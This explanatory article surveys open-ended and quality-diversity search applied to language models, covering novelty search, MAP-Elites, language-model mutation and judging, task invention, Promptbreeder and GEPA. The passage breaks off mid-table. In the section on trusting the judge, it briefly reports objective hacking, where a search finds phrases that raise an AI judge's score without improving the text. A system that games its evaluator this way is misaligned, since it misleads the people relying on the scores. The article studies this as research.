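# Open-ended search for self-improving language models: methods, evidence and safety

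## What is open-ended search?

Open-ended search is a group of computer science methods that look for new solutions by building on a growing collection of varied earlier ones. An open-ended method keeps lower-scoring candidates that differ from the others, because one of them may lead to something better later, whereas an ordinary optimisation method works only on the current best and drops the rest. Open-ended methods come from evolutionary computing, which uses the mechanics of natural selection to solve design problems, and researchers have applied them to large language models since about 2022.

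A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its prompt, which is the text it is given as instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. To make it carry out a task over many steps, a developer wraps it in a program that supplies the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores notes and determines when to stop. This program is called the harness, and the model and its harness together are called an agent.

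A search for a better agent can change the prompt, the harness or the weights. A prompt is a few lines of text, which a person can read, test in minutes and undo. The harness is code, so changing it can give the agent a new tool or a second round of checking. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, makes changes of this kind. Changing the weights means training the model, which can alter its behaviour on every task at once, and nobody can tell the effect just by reading the new weights. Most searches don't change the weights directly, though some affect them indirectly. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a search that evolves hard but solvable questions for a model to train on, so the questions it keeps shape the weights.

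### Climbing, and how it gets stuck

Every method here repeats the same loop. The search makes a changed copy of a candidate, called a mutation, then runs the copy and records a score, which evolutionary computing calls fitness. It then decides which candidates to keep and which of those to copy next. If the candidates are prompts, a mutation is a rewritten prompt, now usually written by another language model, and the score might be the share of test questions that a model answers correctly with that prompt. The loop needs a way to run and score each prompt, but no theory of why one prompt beats another.

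The simplest way to select is hill climbing, which keeps the copy if it beats the current best and discards it otherwise. This works when small improvements lead all the way to the goal, but often they don't. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. A search that rewards only moving the fingers apart will never find the way out. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. They call the inward push a stepping stone, meaning a candidate that may score poorly but leads to a better one.

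The obvious repair is a better score, one that also rewards the stepping stones. But to write such a score you have to know the stepping stones in advance, and for an ambitious goal nobody does. Lehman and Stanley therefore tried something more radical and took the goal out of selection altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from everything before it. The experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour as a list of numbers. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

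ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the behaviours most similar to the candidate's, drawn from the current population and an archive of past discoveries. Candidates in less crowded regions get higher values. If a candidate's value passes a threshold, it enters the archive, which slightly lowers the values of later candidates in that region.

They tested this on simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small evolving neural network. Ordinary search scored a robot by how close it finished to the goal. The maze was designed to make this score misleading, with dead ends that ran close to the goal. Novelty search also used the finishing position, but rewarded robots for finishing where others had not. All other settings were the same. On the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Score-based search succeeded in 3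 of 40, about the same as a control that selected robots at random, which succeeded in 4. On an easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials (roughly 18,000 against 56,000).

In the maze, the walls keep a search for novelty from wandering forever. There are endless ways to wire a network but only so many places a robot can finish, and once the easy places are used up, robots can reach new ones only by steering better. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls, so that robots could always finish somewhere new by driving off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for score-based search, which is not a significant difference. Applying the idea to text carries a serious risk of the same failure, because a prompt can differ from every earlier prompt in endless ways that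 have no bearing on the task, and text has no equivalent of the maze's walls to limit them.

The results also depend on how the search defines difference. When it compared robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners of the maze could look identical, and success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Recording finishing positions less precisely did much less harm. When the maze was divided into only 16 squares and robots that finished in the same square counted as the same, the search still found the goal but took about three times as long.

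### MAP-Elites: the best of each kind

Novelty search does not measure how good a candidate is, which is a drawback when the goal is to find good solutions. Quality-diversity search restores a quality score but uses it only to compare similar candidates. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) defines its aim as a collection that is as varied as possible, with each member as good as possible of its kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity method, which is simple enough to run by hand.

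Before the search starts, the user picks a score and a few descriptors. A descriptor is a measurable feature of a candidate that says what kind of thing it is, such as the height and weight of a robot. The user cuts each descriptor into ranges, and the ranges together form a grid of cells. Then:

1. Generate some random candidates. Score each one, measure its descriptors and put it in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
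2. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with equal chance, and mutate its occupant.
3. Score the child and measure its descriptors. These determine its cell, which may or may not be its parent's.
4. If that cell is empty, the child moves in. If another candidate already sits there, the child replaces it only by scoring higher.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The filled grid is the archive. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a fast, heavy robot doesn't replace a slower, lighter one.

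Two numbers describe how full and how good the archive is. Coverage is the share of cells with an occupant. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley use as their main measure, is the sum of the occupants' scores, so it can rise even when coverage falls. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) evolved small programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer. It compared one language model writing the mutations with four copies of that model, given the same total number of calls. The four copies filled slightly fewer cells (59.0% against 63.0%) but reached a higher QD-score (29.85 against 20.46), because the programs in those cells were better. Four different models did best on both measures, with 80.6% coverage and a QD-score of 45.90.

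Suppose we want a prompt for solving a set of 100 arithmetic word problems, and the score is the share of correct answers. The two descriptors are length (short or long) and reasoning style (answer directly, work step by step, or draft an answer and then check it), so there are six cells.

The search starts with a short, direct prompt that scores 0.50. A mutation adds "work step by step". The model now writes out its reasoning but sometimes doesn't state a clear final answer, and the score drops to 0.44. Hill climbing discards the new prompt because it scores lower than the original. MAP-Elites keeps it because the cell for short, step-by-step prompts is empty. Some rounds later, MAP-Elites picks that cell, and another mutation adds "put the answer on the last line". The resulting prompt is still short and step by step, so it belongs in its parent's cell, and it replaces the parent because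 it scores higher, at 0.63.

| New prompt | Score | Best so far under hill climbing | Archive after the step | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, direct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Short, step by step | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.44 | 2 of 6 | 0.94 |
| The same, with the answer on the last line | 0.63 | 0.50 (has discarded the parent) | 0.50 and 0.63 | 2 of 6 | 1.13 |

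The 0.44 prompt is the stepping stone. Hill climbing could reach 0.63 only if a single mutation made both edits. The last step raises the QD-score but leaves coverage unchanged. With 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 0.5 by about five percentage points either way, so the 0.44 prompt may not have been worse. Lucky scores are more of a problem for the archive than unlucky ones. A prompt can enter an empty cell even with an unlucky score, but one that scored 0.63 by luck will block later prompts that are really better.

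To see whether real searches use stepping stones like this, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of their solutions in a task where small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most networks had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, but when they traced the full ancestry of four of the final networks, they found ancestors in distant regions. On this task, MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary search that selected for performance alone, even though MAP-Elites spread its search over the whole grid.

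A broader search can find weaker solutions, though. In Mouret and Clune's second experiment, with simulated soft-bodied robots, MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than its rivals, but its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. Counting only the cells each method filled, MAP-Elites' robots were on average further than its rivals' from the best known design for their cell. Mouret and Clune called all these data preliminary. I expect a broad search to help more on deceptive problems, and most of the archive to be wasted effort where plain climbing already works.

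In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) ran MAP-Elites on prompts, using the number of worked examples, the prompt's length and the requested number of reasoning steps as descriptors. They compared it with random sampling on seven language tasks and four small models, scoring each prompt on 50 questions. They measured the share of the grid that held prompts answering more than 55% of the questions correctly. This share passed 60% in 21 of 28 pairings of task and model with MAP-Elites and in 6 with random sampling, but the difference was statistically significant on only two tasks. On a logical deduction task, both methods reached only 20%, because only prompts without examples did well.

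This shows that MAP-Elites can fill a grid with decent prompts, but not that the archive helps a search get past deception, since the experiment didn't include a hill climber for comparison. The reasoning descriptor is also odd because the experimenters cut every reply off after three tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model told to think in ten steps had no room to write any of them down.

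Pugh, Soros and Stanley looked for weaknesses in MAP-Elites using larger mazes. One weakness is that each cell keeps only its highest-scoring candidate, so the search discards a worse candidate of the same kind even when it could lead to a better one. In 3 of 20 runs on their easiest maze, the grid filled completely, yet many cells held robots that never left the first trap. A variant that gave each cell a second slot, which a lower-scoring robot could sometimes take, made significantly more progress on both harder mazes when finishing position defined the grid.

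The other weak point is the choice of descriptors. In a maze, a grid of finishing positions leads the search towards the goal, because the goal is itself a position. A grid of the directions a robot mostly faced gives no such guidance, and in the harder mazes every search that relied on it alone made less progress than plain score-based search. The remedy in the maze work was to search with both kinds of descriptor at once. Prompt length looks more like facing direction, because a search can find prompts of every length without getting any closer to one that works.

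### When is a search open-ended?

So far, "open-ended" has meant only that a search avoids committing to one option. In the stronger sense, the search keeps producing new and worthwhile things indefinitely, and researchers have long disagreed about how to define that. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that later work often starts from. For example, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) reviews several rival definitions and adopts this one. Under this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as prompts, programs or designs, while an observer watches and tries to predict the artifacts still to come. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

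Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over random outcomes.

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, something more surprising is always on its way.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

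They illustrate this with a student who reads a research lab's papers. The lab is open-ended for the student if it keeps publishing surprising papers and the earlier ones help the student understand them.

Each condition excludes cases that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer has worked out the statistics of the static, no later frame is more surprising than the last. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays surprising, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A program that keeps improving at Go can be open-ended for a strong human player but not for someone who already knows perfect play.

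MAP-Elites on a fixed grid fails this test, as the six-cell example shows. With 100 questions, a score can take only 101 values. Every replacement must raise the score in its cell, so each cell can accept at most 101 prompts and the whole grid at most 606. The archive therefore eventually stops changing. The search can keep producing children, but if the way of mutating also stays the same, they all come from the same parents by the same process. An observer can learn what such children look like, and the search is then like the television showing static. Mouret and Clune also concluded from the design itself that MAP-Elites "by definition, cannot exhibit open-ended evolution", because no new kinds of cell can appear. They point out that nature does add new kinds of cell. When beavers build dams, for example, the ponds become places for other species to live.

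Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from an automatically chosen sequence of tasks in a simulated 3D world, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They expect novelty to level off in POET too, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, once the agents can handle every terrain that its encoding can describe. A fixed grid of prompts can be open-ended in this limited sense, as long as there are surprising prompts left to find.

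Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. But the model's output also depends on its prompt. They note that a process that keeps changing the prompt, and checks the results against something outside the model, could in principle be open-ended by continuing to combine ideas in new ways.

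However, this definition does not require the system to get better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without picking up any information that improves its performance. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with a small society of language-model agents, points to a related gap. The conditions that produced more novel artifacts did not produce the most complex ones, and much of the novelty was noise that later work never built on.

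Zhu and Van Roy instead define open-endedness in terms of performance. They define the bit-equivalent of an average reward as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn it. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to time. They work this out for bandits, a standard simplified setting in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward.

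One of their theorems is that a finite set of options can never be open-ended, because naming one of N options takes at most log₂ N bits of information. For a choice among six finished prompts, that limit is about 2.6 bits. The theorem also applies to the set of all prompts up to a fixed length, but there the limit is so high that it hardly matters. For prompts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is over 3,000 bits.

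An infinite supply of options isn't enough either if the options are unrelated. Trying one then teaches the agent nothing about the rest, and the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tries. In the environment that does qualify, each option combines components from an endless list, and each component adds or subtracts its own unknown amount. About one in six components is helpful. An agent that finds a helpful component can use it in every later choice and look for the next.

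## How does a language model drive the search?

A search can only progress if some of its mutations work. This was easy to arrange for the robots in the maze, because a small change to a neural network's weights usually makes a small change in behaviour. But changing one character of a program at random will probably stop it from running, and if it still runs, it may do something else entirely.

Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computing that evolves programs, restricts its edits so that more of the resulting programs run. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), most of its methods treat a program as a tree and add whole blocks, such as an if/else statement, instead of single characters. But a person has to choose the blocks for each new problem, and the search can't use anything outside that set.

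*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to edit the programs in the search. The model was trained on changes that programmers published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each change comes with a short message stating its purpose, and the model learned to predict the change from the original file and the message. To mutate a program, the search gives the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function". The model then proposes the kind of change a programmer would make, and programmers' changes mostly leave the program working.

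They compared the model's edits with random edits on a short function that adds up four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They broke the function in up to five places, first by misnaming the four variables one at a time and then by changing the two to a three, and counted how often a single mutation repaired every fault. If a random edit has a 1 in 20 chance of repairing any one fault, it has a 1 in 400 chance of repairing two together and a 1 in 3.2 million chance of repairing five. The measured success rate of random edits also fell exponentially, and with five faults all 100,000 attempts failed. The model could still repair all five. Its success rate dropped only when they added the fifth fault, presumably because a model that understands code can treat four misnamed variables as one mistake.

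The test somewhat favours the model. The message was "Fixed bugs", and a comment in the function explained what it should return. The random operator could not use this information. In an ordinary search, nobody knows what the improved program should look like.

The main experiment was closer to that situation. The programs described two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, which the model had never seen in training, and MAP-Elites sorted them by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells. Each run made about a million mutations, starting from one hand-written robot that barely moved. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Lehman and colleagues then trained the mutation model further on the edits that the archive had accepted. More of its edits then produced programs that ran, and both coverage and the QD-score rose, though further rounds of training added little. One starting program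 led to a high QD-score, but its fast robots moved chaotically in ways that seemed to suit only flat ground, so Lehman and colleagues left them out when they later trained models to design robots for other terrains.

### Variation by example

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Crossover* that an ordinary language model can generate new candidates without special training. The search lists several candidates from its population in a prompt, and the model continues the pattern by writing another. Given three prompts for arithmetic problems, for example, the model would write a fourth that resembles them. Crossover is the term in evolutionary computing for any operation that combines several parents, which here are the candidates in the prompt.

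Many of the child programs still fail. On the same robot task, about 30% of the programs written by a model with six billion weights were valid. That is enough when testing a program takes little compute, since the search can discard the rest. Putting more parents in the prompt generally produced more varied robots.

The advantage shrinks where random edits do little damage. When the task was to evolve a string of ten bits into all ones, ordinary crossover succeeded in all 20 runs and the language model in 16 of 20. Another experiment evolved prompts for an image generator, which tolerates garbled text. Cutting two prompts and joining the pieces worked about as well as the language model, but the model did clearly better when its own prompt included a line describing the goal. So a language model helps because it keeps candidates well formed and can use a plain description of what the search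 is for.

### A model that also judges

A simulator can supply the score and descriptors that MAP-Elites needs for a robot, but no simple program can tell how good or how romantic a story is. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, asked a language model to do it. One of their tasks was a short story about a spy and a politician, with a single descriptor running from horror to romance. Each round works like this:

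1. The search picks a story from the archive and puts it in a prompt with others from nearby cells. A language model continues the pattern with a new story.
2. A judge model answers whether this is a high-quality story on the topic, yes or no. The score comes from how probable the judge finds "yes" compared with "no", which gives a finer scale than the answer alone.
3. The judge answers whether the story is romance or horror. The probabilities again give a number, which places the story in one of 20 cells. The cells are narrower near the two ends, because equal steps in the number didn't match equal steps in how the stories read.
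4. The story competes for its cell under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

Over 2,000 rounds, this method reached a higher QD-score than all four alternatives, both on stories and on opinion pieces about eating vegetables. But the same judge steered the search and scored this comparison, so a search that found texts the judge overrated would also have looked successful. Human readers, who didn't know which method had written which text, saw a much smaller difference.

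| Method | QD-score from human ratings | Average human rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites with a model as judge | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Examples drawn from a growing, unfiltered pool | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The archive did better than a search that optimized only for quality, but about as well as a fixed prompt containing three hand-written examples, and readers slightly preferred the fixed prompt's texts. The readers saw only five texts from each run and sorted them into three kinds, so they could have missed finer differences between texts.

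A second experiment used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write poems for a grid of five genres and five tones. The search rewrote poems from the archive and reached a QD-score of 130, against 76 for requesting 200 poems. It still left some cells empty, including limericks, so Bradley and colleagues told the model which genre and tone to aim for. This version only matched plain requests for a poem of a random genre and tone, which used no archive, although it beat them with an older version of GPT-4. If you can name every cell in advance, you may be able to ask for each one directly, unless good candidates have to be developed from earlier ones.

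### Choosing what is interesting

Even when a model is the judge, someone has to choose the descriptors, and the search doesn't account for anything those descriptors leave out. When the descriptor ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and left out the interaction that was supposed to take place between the two characters.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help choose training tasks for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and reward. An existing method picks the tasks with the most learning progress, defined as the recent change in the agent's success rate. This avoids tasks that are hopeless or already mastered, but the agent can still get stuck on trivial variations, such as laying out silverware in slightly new ways. OMNI therefore tells the model what the agent can already do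 and asks which other tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001.

OMNI tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, by mixing 15 useful tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the useful and boring tasks and none on the rest, learning progress alone would give the useful tasks 14% of the practice. If the model also labelled every task correctly, their share would rise to more than 99%. In the experiment, OMNI outperformed both random choice and learning progress alone. However, the boring tasks were useful ones repeated several times, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and spotting this kind of repetition is much easier than recognising a promising new idea.

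In this experiment, OMNI chose tasks from a fixed list. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had the model invent the tasks as well. The search picks a task at random from its archive, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks a language model to describe the next task in words, for example crossing a bridge with moving segments. A second call turns the description into code that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards the robot for getting across and ends the attempt if it falls. If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

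The first call included only a small part of the archive, so in another call the model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive. If the task isn't interestingly new, the search drops it before any training. Otherwise an agent trains on it, and an automatic check decides whether the agent has succeeded. The archive keeps both the tasks that agents solved and those they failed, so later proposals can build on the successes and avoid what was too hard.

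This archive has no fixed cells, so it doesn't have to fill up as the six-cell grid of prompts did. Faldor and colleagues say the method could in principle create any task a computer can simulate, but in their experiments it wrote code for one physics simulator, and the robot had six possible actions. The model's judgments of what is interesting also limit the search.

### One model's habits

A model asked for variety tends to repeat itself. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, asked one open-weight model for 1,000 recipes in separate requests that differed only in a meaningless code. The recipes scored 13.1% on a measure of how much of the range of meanings they covered. Showing the model the titles of its earlier recipes and telling it not to repeat them raised the score to 35.1%. Asking first for 100 themes and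 then for ten recipes on each gave 47.0%. Farmer set the model to choose its most probable words, which exaggerates the repetition, and didn't measure the recipes' quality. Still, the model could already produce much of the missing variety when given a better prompt.

Another option is to use several models. DEI, the system that Donaghy and Rastogi built in May 2026 to evolve fighting programs, runs four searches in parallel, each with its own archive. The mixed version uses GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the four searches makes 62 model calls per round, so their total of 248 nearly matches the 250 calls a single search makes when run alone. One call in ten writes a program from scratch, and the rest mutate a program from the archive. After each round, every search sends its best program to the other three, where new programs must fight it. It also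 enters each archive where its cell is empty.

These exchanges show how differently the models write. When the four models differed, 42% to 48% of the programs that a search received landed in cells it had left empty. When all four were copies of one model, the figure was 9% to 35%, depending on the model. This fits the wider coverage of the mixed group's combined archive. The paper contradicts itself on the QD-score, however. A table puts the mixed group well ahead, but a caption gives the copies the highest final value.

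The evidence for better individual programs is weaker. Donaghy and Rastogi tested the best programs against a held-out set written by people. Claude Sonnet's best program won or tied 85.0% of these fights in the mixed group, 82.5% among copies and 77.5% alone, but repeated runs differed by several points, so the gap between the mixed group and copies could easily be luck. Claude Haiku gained more, with 70.0% in the mixed group against 53.8% among copies. Some of Haiku's gain may have come from receiving a stronger model's programs, which would help even if the models had identical habits. All of these results come from one game.

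### Can the judge be trusted?

A simulator determines which of the fighting programs wins, but only the judge, a language model, evaluates the stories. To check the judge, Bradley and colleagues had six people, all co-authors or colleagues, read 140 texts, with two readers for each. In sorting texts into broad kinds, such as romance, horror or neither, the judge agreed with a reader 73% of the time, as often as the two readers agreed with each other. When both readers gave the same answer, the judge matched it 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if that answer wasn't "neither".

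The judge was less reliable on quality. Its scores generally rose with readers' ratings, but among the texts it scored highest, from 0.995 to 1, scores and ratings were unrelated. This is a problem because a search that always keeps the higher-scoring text pushes its archive into that range. Bradley and colleagues suspect objective hacking, in which the search finds phrases that raise the judge's score without improving the text for readers.

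The hand-written starting examples also mattered. Without them, the search reached a comparable QD-score based on the judge's ratings, but the readers' average rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. A cruder judge, which measured how close a text's meaning was to a description of the topic, did even worse in most comparisons. Its highest-scoring texts nearly repeated the description.

These checks can't show whether a judge favours its own style. GPT-4 both wrote and rated the poems, but the human readers didn't rate them, so there are no human scores to compare with GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by no more than a point, though a biased judge can also be consistent. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the poems and GPT-4 rated them, the search's lead over the other methods grew, so the lead doesn't depend on GPT-4 rating its own work. This doesn't rule out bias, because one model wrote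 all the poems in each comparison, and any bias towards its style would have raised every method's score alike.

A judge's bias toward its own texts would do more damage in a search that mixes models. If one of the models writing the texts were also the judge, its texts could displace better ones from the archive's cells, and the archive would lose the variety that the other models brought. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots.

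## How does a language model evolve its own prompts?

A language model can both rewrite a prompt and answer the test questions used to score it, so a search over prompts needs few other components. Early methods gave the model a fixed instruction for rewriting prompts. Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), shows a model questions with their answers, has it suggest instructions that could have produced those answers, and keeps the suggestions that score best. OPRO (Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses one elaborate rewriting instruction and scores each new prompt on a small fixed set of problems. EvoPrompt (Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from a population of hand-written prompts and uses fixed instructions to mutate and combine them.

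### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) uses search to change both the prompts and the instructions for rewriting them. Each member of the population contains two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. The model reads a question with the first task-prompt and writes out some reasoning, then reads that reasoning with the second and gives a final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." In some experiments, a member also includes two or three worked answers that turned out to be correct, which the model sees as examples.

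The search creates each of the 50 starting members by adding a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style" (for example, "Let's think step by step") to a one-line description of the problem. It picks both at random from lists the researchers supplied. The model turns the combined text into a task-prompt, so the population starts out varied.

Selection works by tournament. The search picks two members of the population at random and scores each on 100 training questions. A mutated copy of the winner then overwrites the loser. The search makes this copy with one of nine mutation operators, which fall into five classes.

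| Class | What the model receives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The problem description alone, or the mutation-prompt followed by a task-prompt | A new task-prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | A list of task-prompts from the population, or of past champions among the member's ancestors | A task-prompt that continues the list |
| Hyper-mutation | A mutation-prompt with a request to improve it, or the problem description with a thinking style | A new mutation-prompt, which the model at once applies to the task-prompt |
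| Lamarckian | Worked answers that were correct | A task-prompt that could have led to them |
| Crossover and shuffling | Nothing | A task-prompt copied from another member, or a fresh choice of worked answers |

The Lamarckian class is named after Lamarck, the biologist who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Some operators depend on quirks of the model. When given a list of prompts with the best one last, the model tended to write a near copy of that prompt. Fernando and colleagues got more varied prompts by keeping the same order but falsely telling the model that the list ran from best to worst.

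Suppose member A answers 71 of its 100 questions correctly and member B answers 64. The search keeps A, copies it, and randomly picks the operator that improves a mutation-prompt. A's mutation-prompt is an instruction to explain the task-prompt as a good teacher would to a child. The search puts the words "Please summarize and improve the following instruction" before this mutation-prompt and gives both to the model. The model writes "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child", a mutation-prompt that appeared in a real run. It then applies the new mutation-prompt to A's task-prompt, "Convert the words into equations and solve them", and might produce "Turn the story into a sum, then work it out". The copy, with its new task-prompt and mutation-prompt, replaces B. In one case out of ten, the search also replaces a task-prompt with one from another member, favouring members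 with high scores.

A mutation-prompt spreads only if the task-prompts it produces win their tournaments, because the process doesn't score mutation-prompts directly. Each member is tested on 100 questions, so luck decides many of the tournaments.

Fernando and colleagues ran the search with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model of the time, and tested the best member on held-out questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Promptbreeder scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's prompt, 77.9% for APE's, and 60.5% for the better of two hand-written prompts that tell the model to plan first. On multiple-choice algebra, Promptbreeder scored 62.2% and APE 45.7%. On an addition and subtraction set, Promptbreeder scored 87.8%, higher than the other methods with PaLM 2-L but below the 92.2% that a hand-written prompt had reached with an older OpenAI model. These results date from 2023 and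 are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain.

The winning prompts can be very strange. The one for GSM8K was the word SOLUTION and a stray quotation mark. When members of the population also carried worked answers, those examples accounted for most of the performance, and the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense, such as "The mutant" and "mutant", the best pair for addition and subtraction.

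On ETHOS, a hate speech detection test, the search produced two long prompts that list criteria for the model to check. They scored 89%, against 80% for the one-line instruction "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". When the researchers repeated the search with the uninformative description "Solve the Problem", it still reached 81.6%. With that description but without the Lamarckian operator, it reached only 64.6%, presumably because the worked answers the operator uses were then the best information about the task.

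This experiment also gives some idea of how much the search gains by changing its own mutation-prompts. The score was 68.7% with the Lamarckian operator but without hyper-mutation or the random choice of starting task-prompts and mutation-prompts. Restoring hyper-mutation raised it to 70.4%, and then restoring the varied starting mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. Restoring the varied starting task-prompts added the remaining eight points or so. The order in which the parts are restored can change how much each seems to contribute. Varied starting task-prompts also helped most on the arithmetic sets. Removing hyper-mutation lowered scores there in most cases, but these comparisons used a population of only ten and 200 evaluations.

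Promptbreeder is self-referential in the sense that the model rewrites the instructions that govern how it rewrites prompts. Much else stays fixed:

- the model's weights
- the score, which is always accuracy on questions that people supplied
- the tournament, the nine operators and the arrangement of two task-prompts in a row
- the sentence that tells the model to improve a mutation-prompt

In the GSM8K run, the most successful evolved mutation-prompt was that last sentence from the researchers with one letter changed: "Please summarise and improve the following instruction". It produced a better task-prompt 24% of the time, more often than any mutation-prompt the model had worded itself.

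### GEPA: reading the record of a failure

A score of 64 out of 100 shows how many answers were wrong, but not why. Promptbreeder's model mostly rewrites prompts without seeing failed answers, and a run takes 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations of 100 questions each, or 100,000 to 200,000 answered questions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model a record of what happened when the system ran. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on systems that contain one or more prompts, such as a program that searches for documents, summarises them and searches again.

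1. Pick a candidate and run it on a few training tasks. Save the trace, which is the text of everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning and its use of tools.
2. Score each run and collect any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or the list of requirements that an answer failed to meet.
3. Choose one of the system's prompts, taking them in turn. Give a language model that prompt with the traces, scores and feedback, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better version.
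4. Run the new version on the same few tasks. If it doesn't score higher, discard it.
5. If it does, score it on every task in a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The evolved prompts are readable. In one system that answers questions using facts from several documents, the original prompt for the second search did little more than name the input and output fields. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually finds a document about only one part of the question, so the second should look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question. The prompt includes an example in which the question is about a whole region but the first document gives the population of a small parish, so the second search should be for the region.

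In step 1, GEPA doesn't simply pick the candidate with the best average. It looks at each validation task separately, finds the highest score on that task, and keeps as possible parents only the candidates that reach it. Suppose there are three prompts and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.53 |
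| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A has the best average, so hill climbing would work only on A. GEPA also keeps B, because B is the best on task 3 and may contain an idea that A lacks. It picks parents in proportion to the number of tasks they lead, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. C can't be a parent because it leads no task, although its average is far above B's. Under the textbook definition, C would also be on the Pareto front, because neither A nor B matches it on all three tasks. GEPA applies that test only to the task leaders, removing any that another leader equals or beats on every task.

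Keeping the best prompt for each task is close to MAP-Elites with one cell per task, except that one prompt can hold many cells. It avoids having to choose descriptors, since the tasks define what counts as different. But luck is a bigger problem than in MAP-Elites, because a prompt can win a cell by answering one hard question correctly by chance.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this selection rule with two alternatives on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always rewriting the best candidate raised the average by 6.1 points, keeping the top four raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

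The GEPA paper also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model try each problem several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. It used 24,000 trials (scored attempts) per task.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Starting prompt | GRPO, 24,000 trials | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
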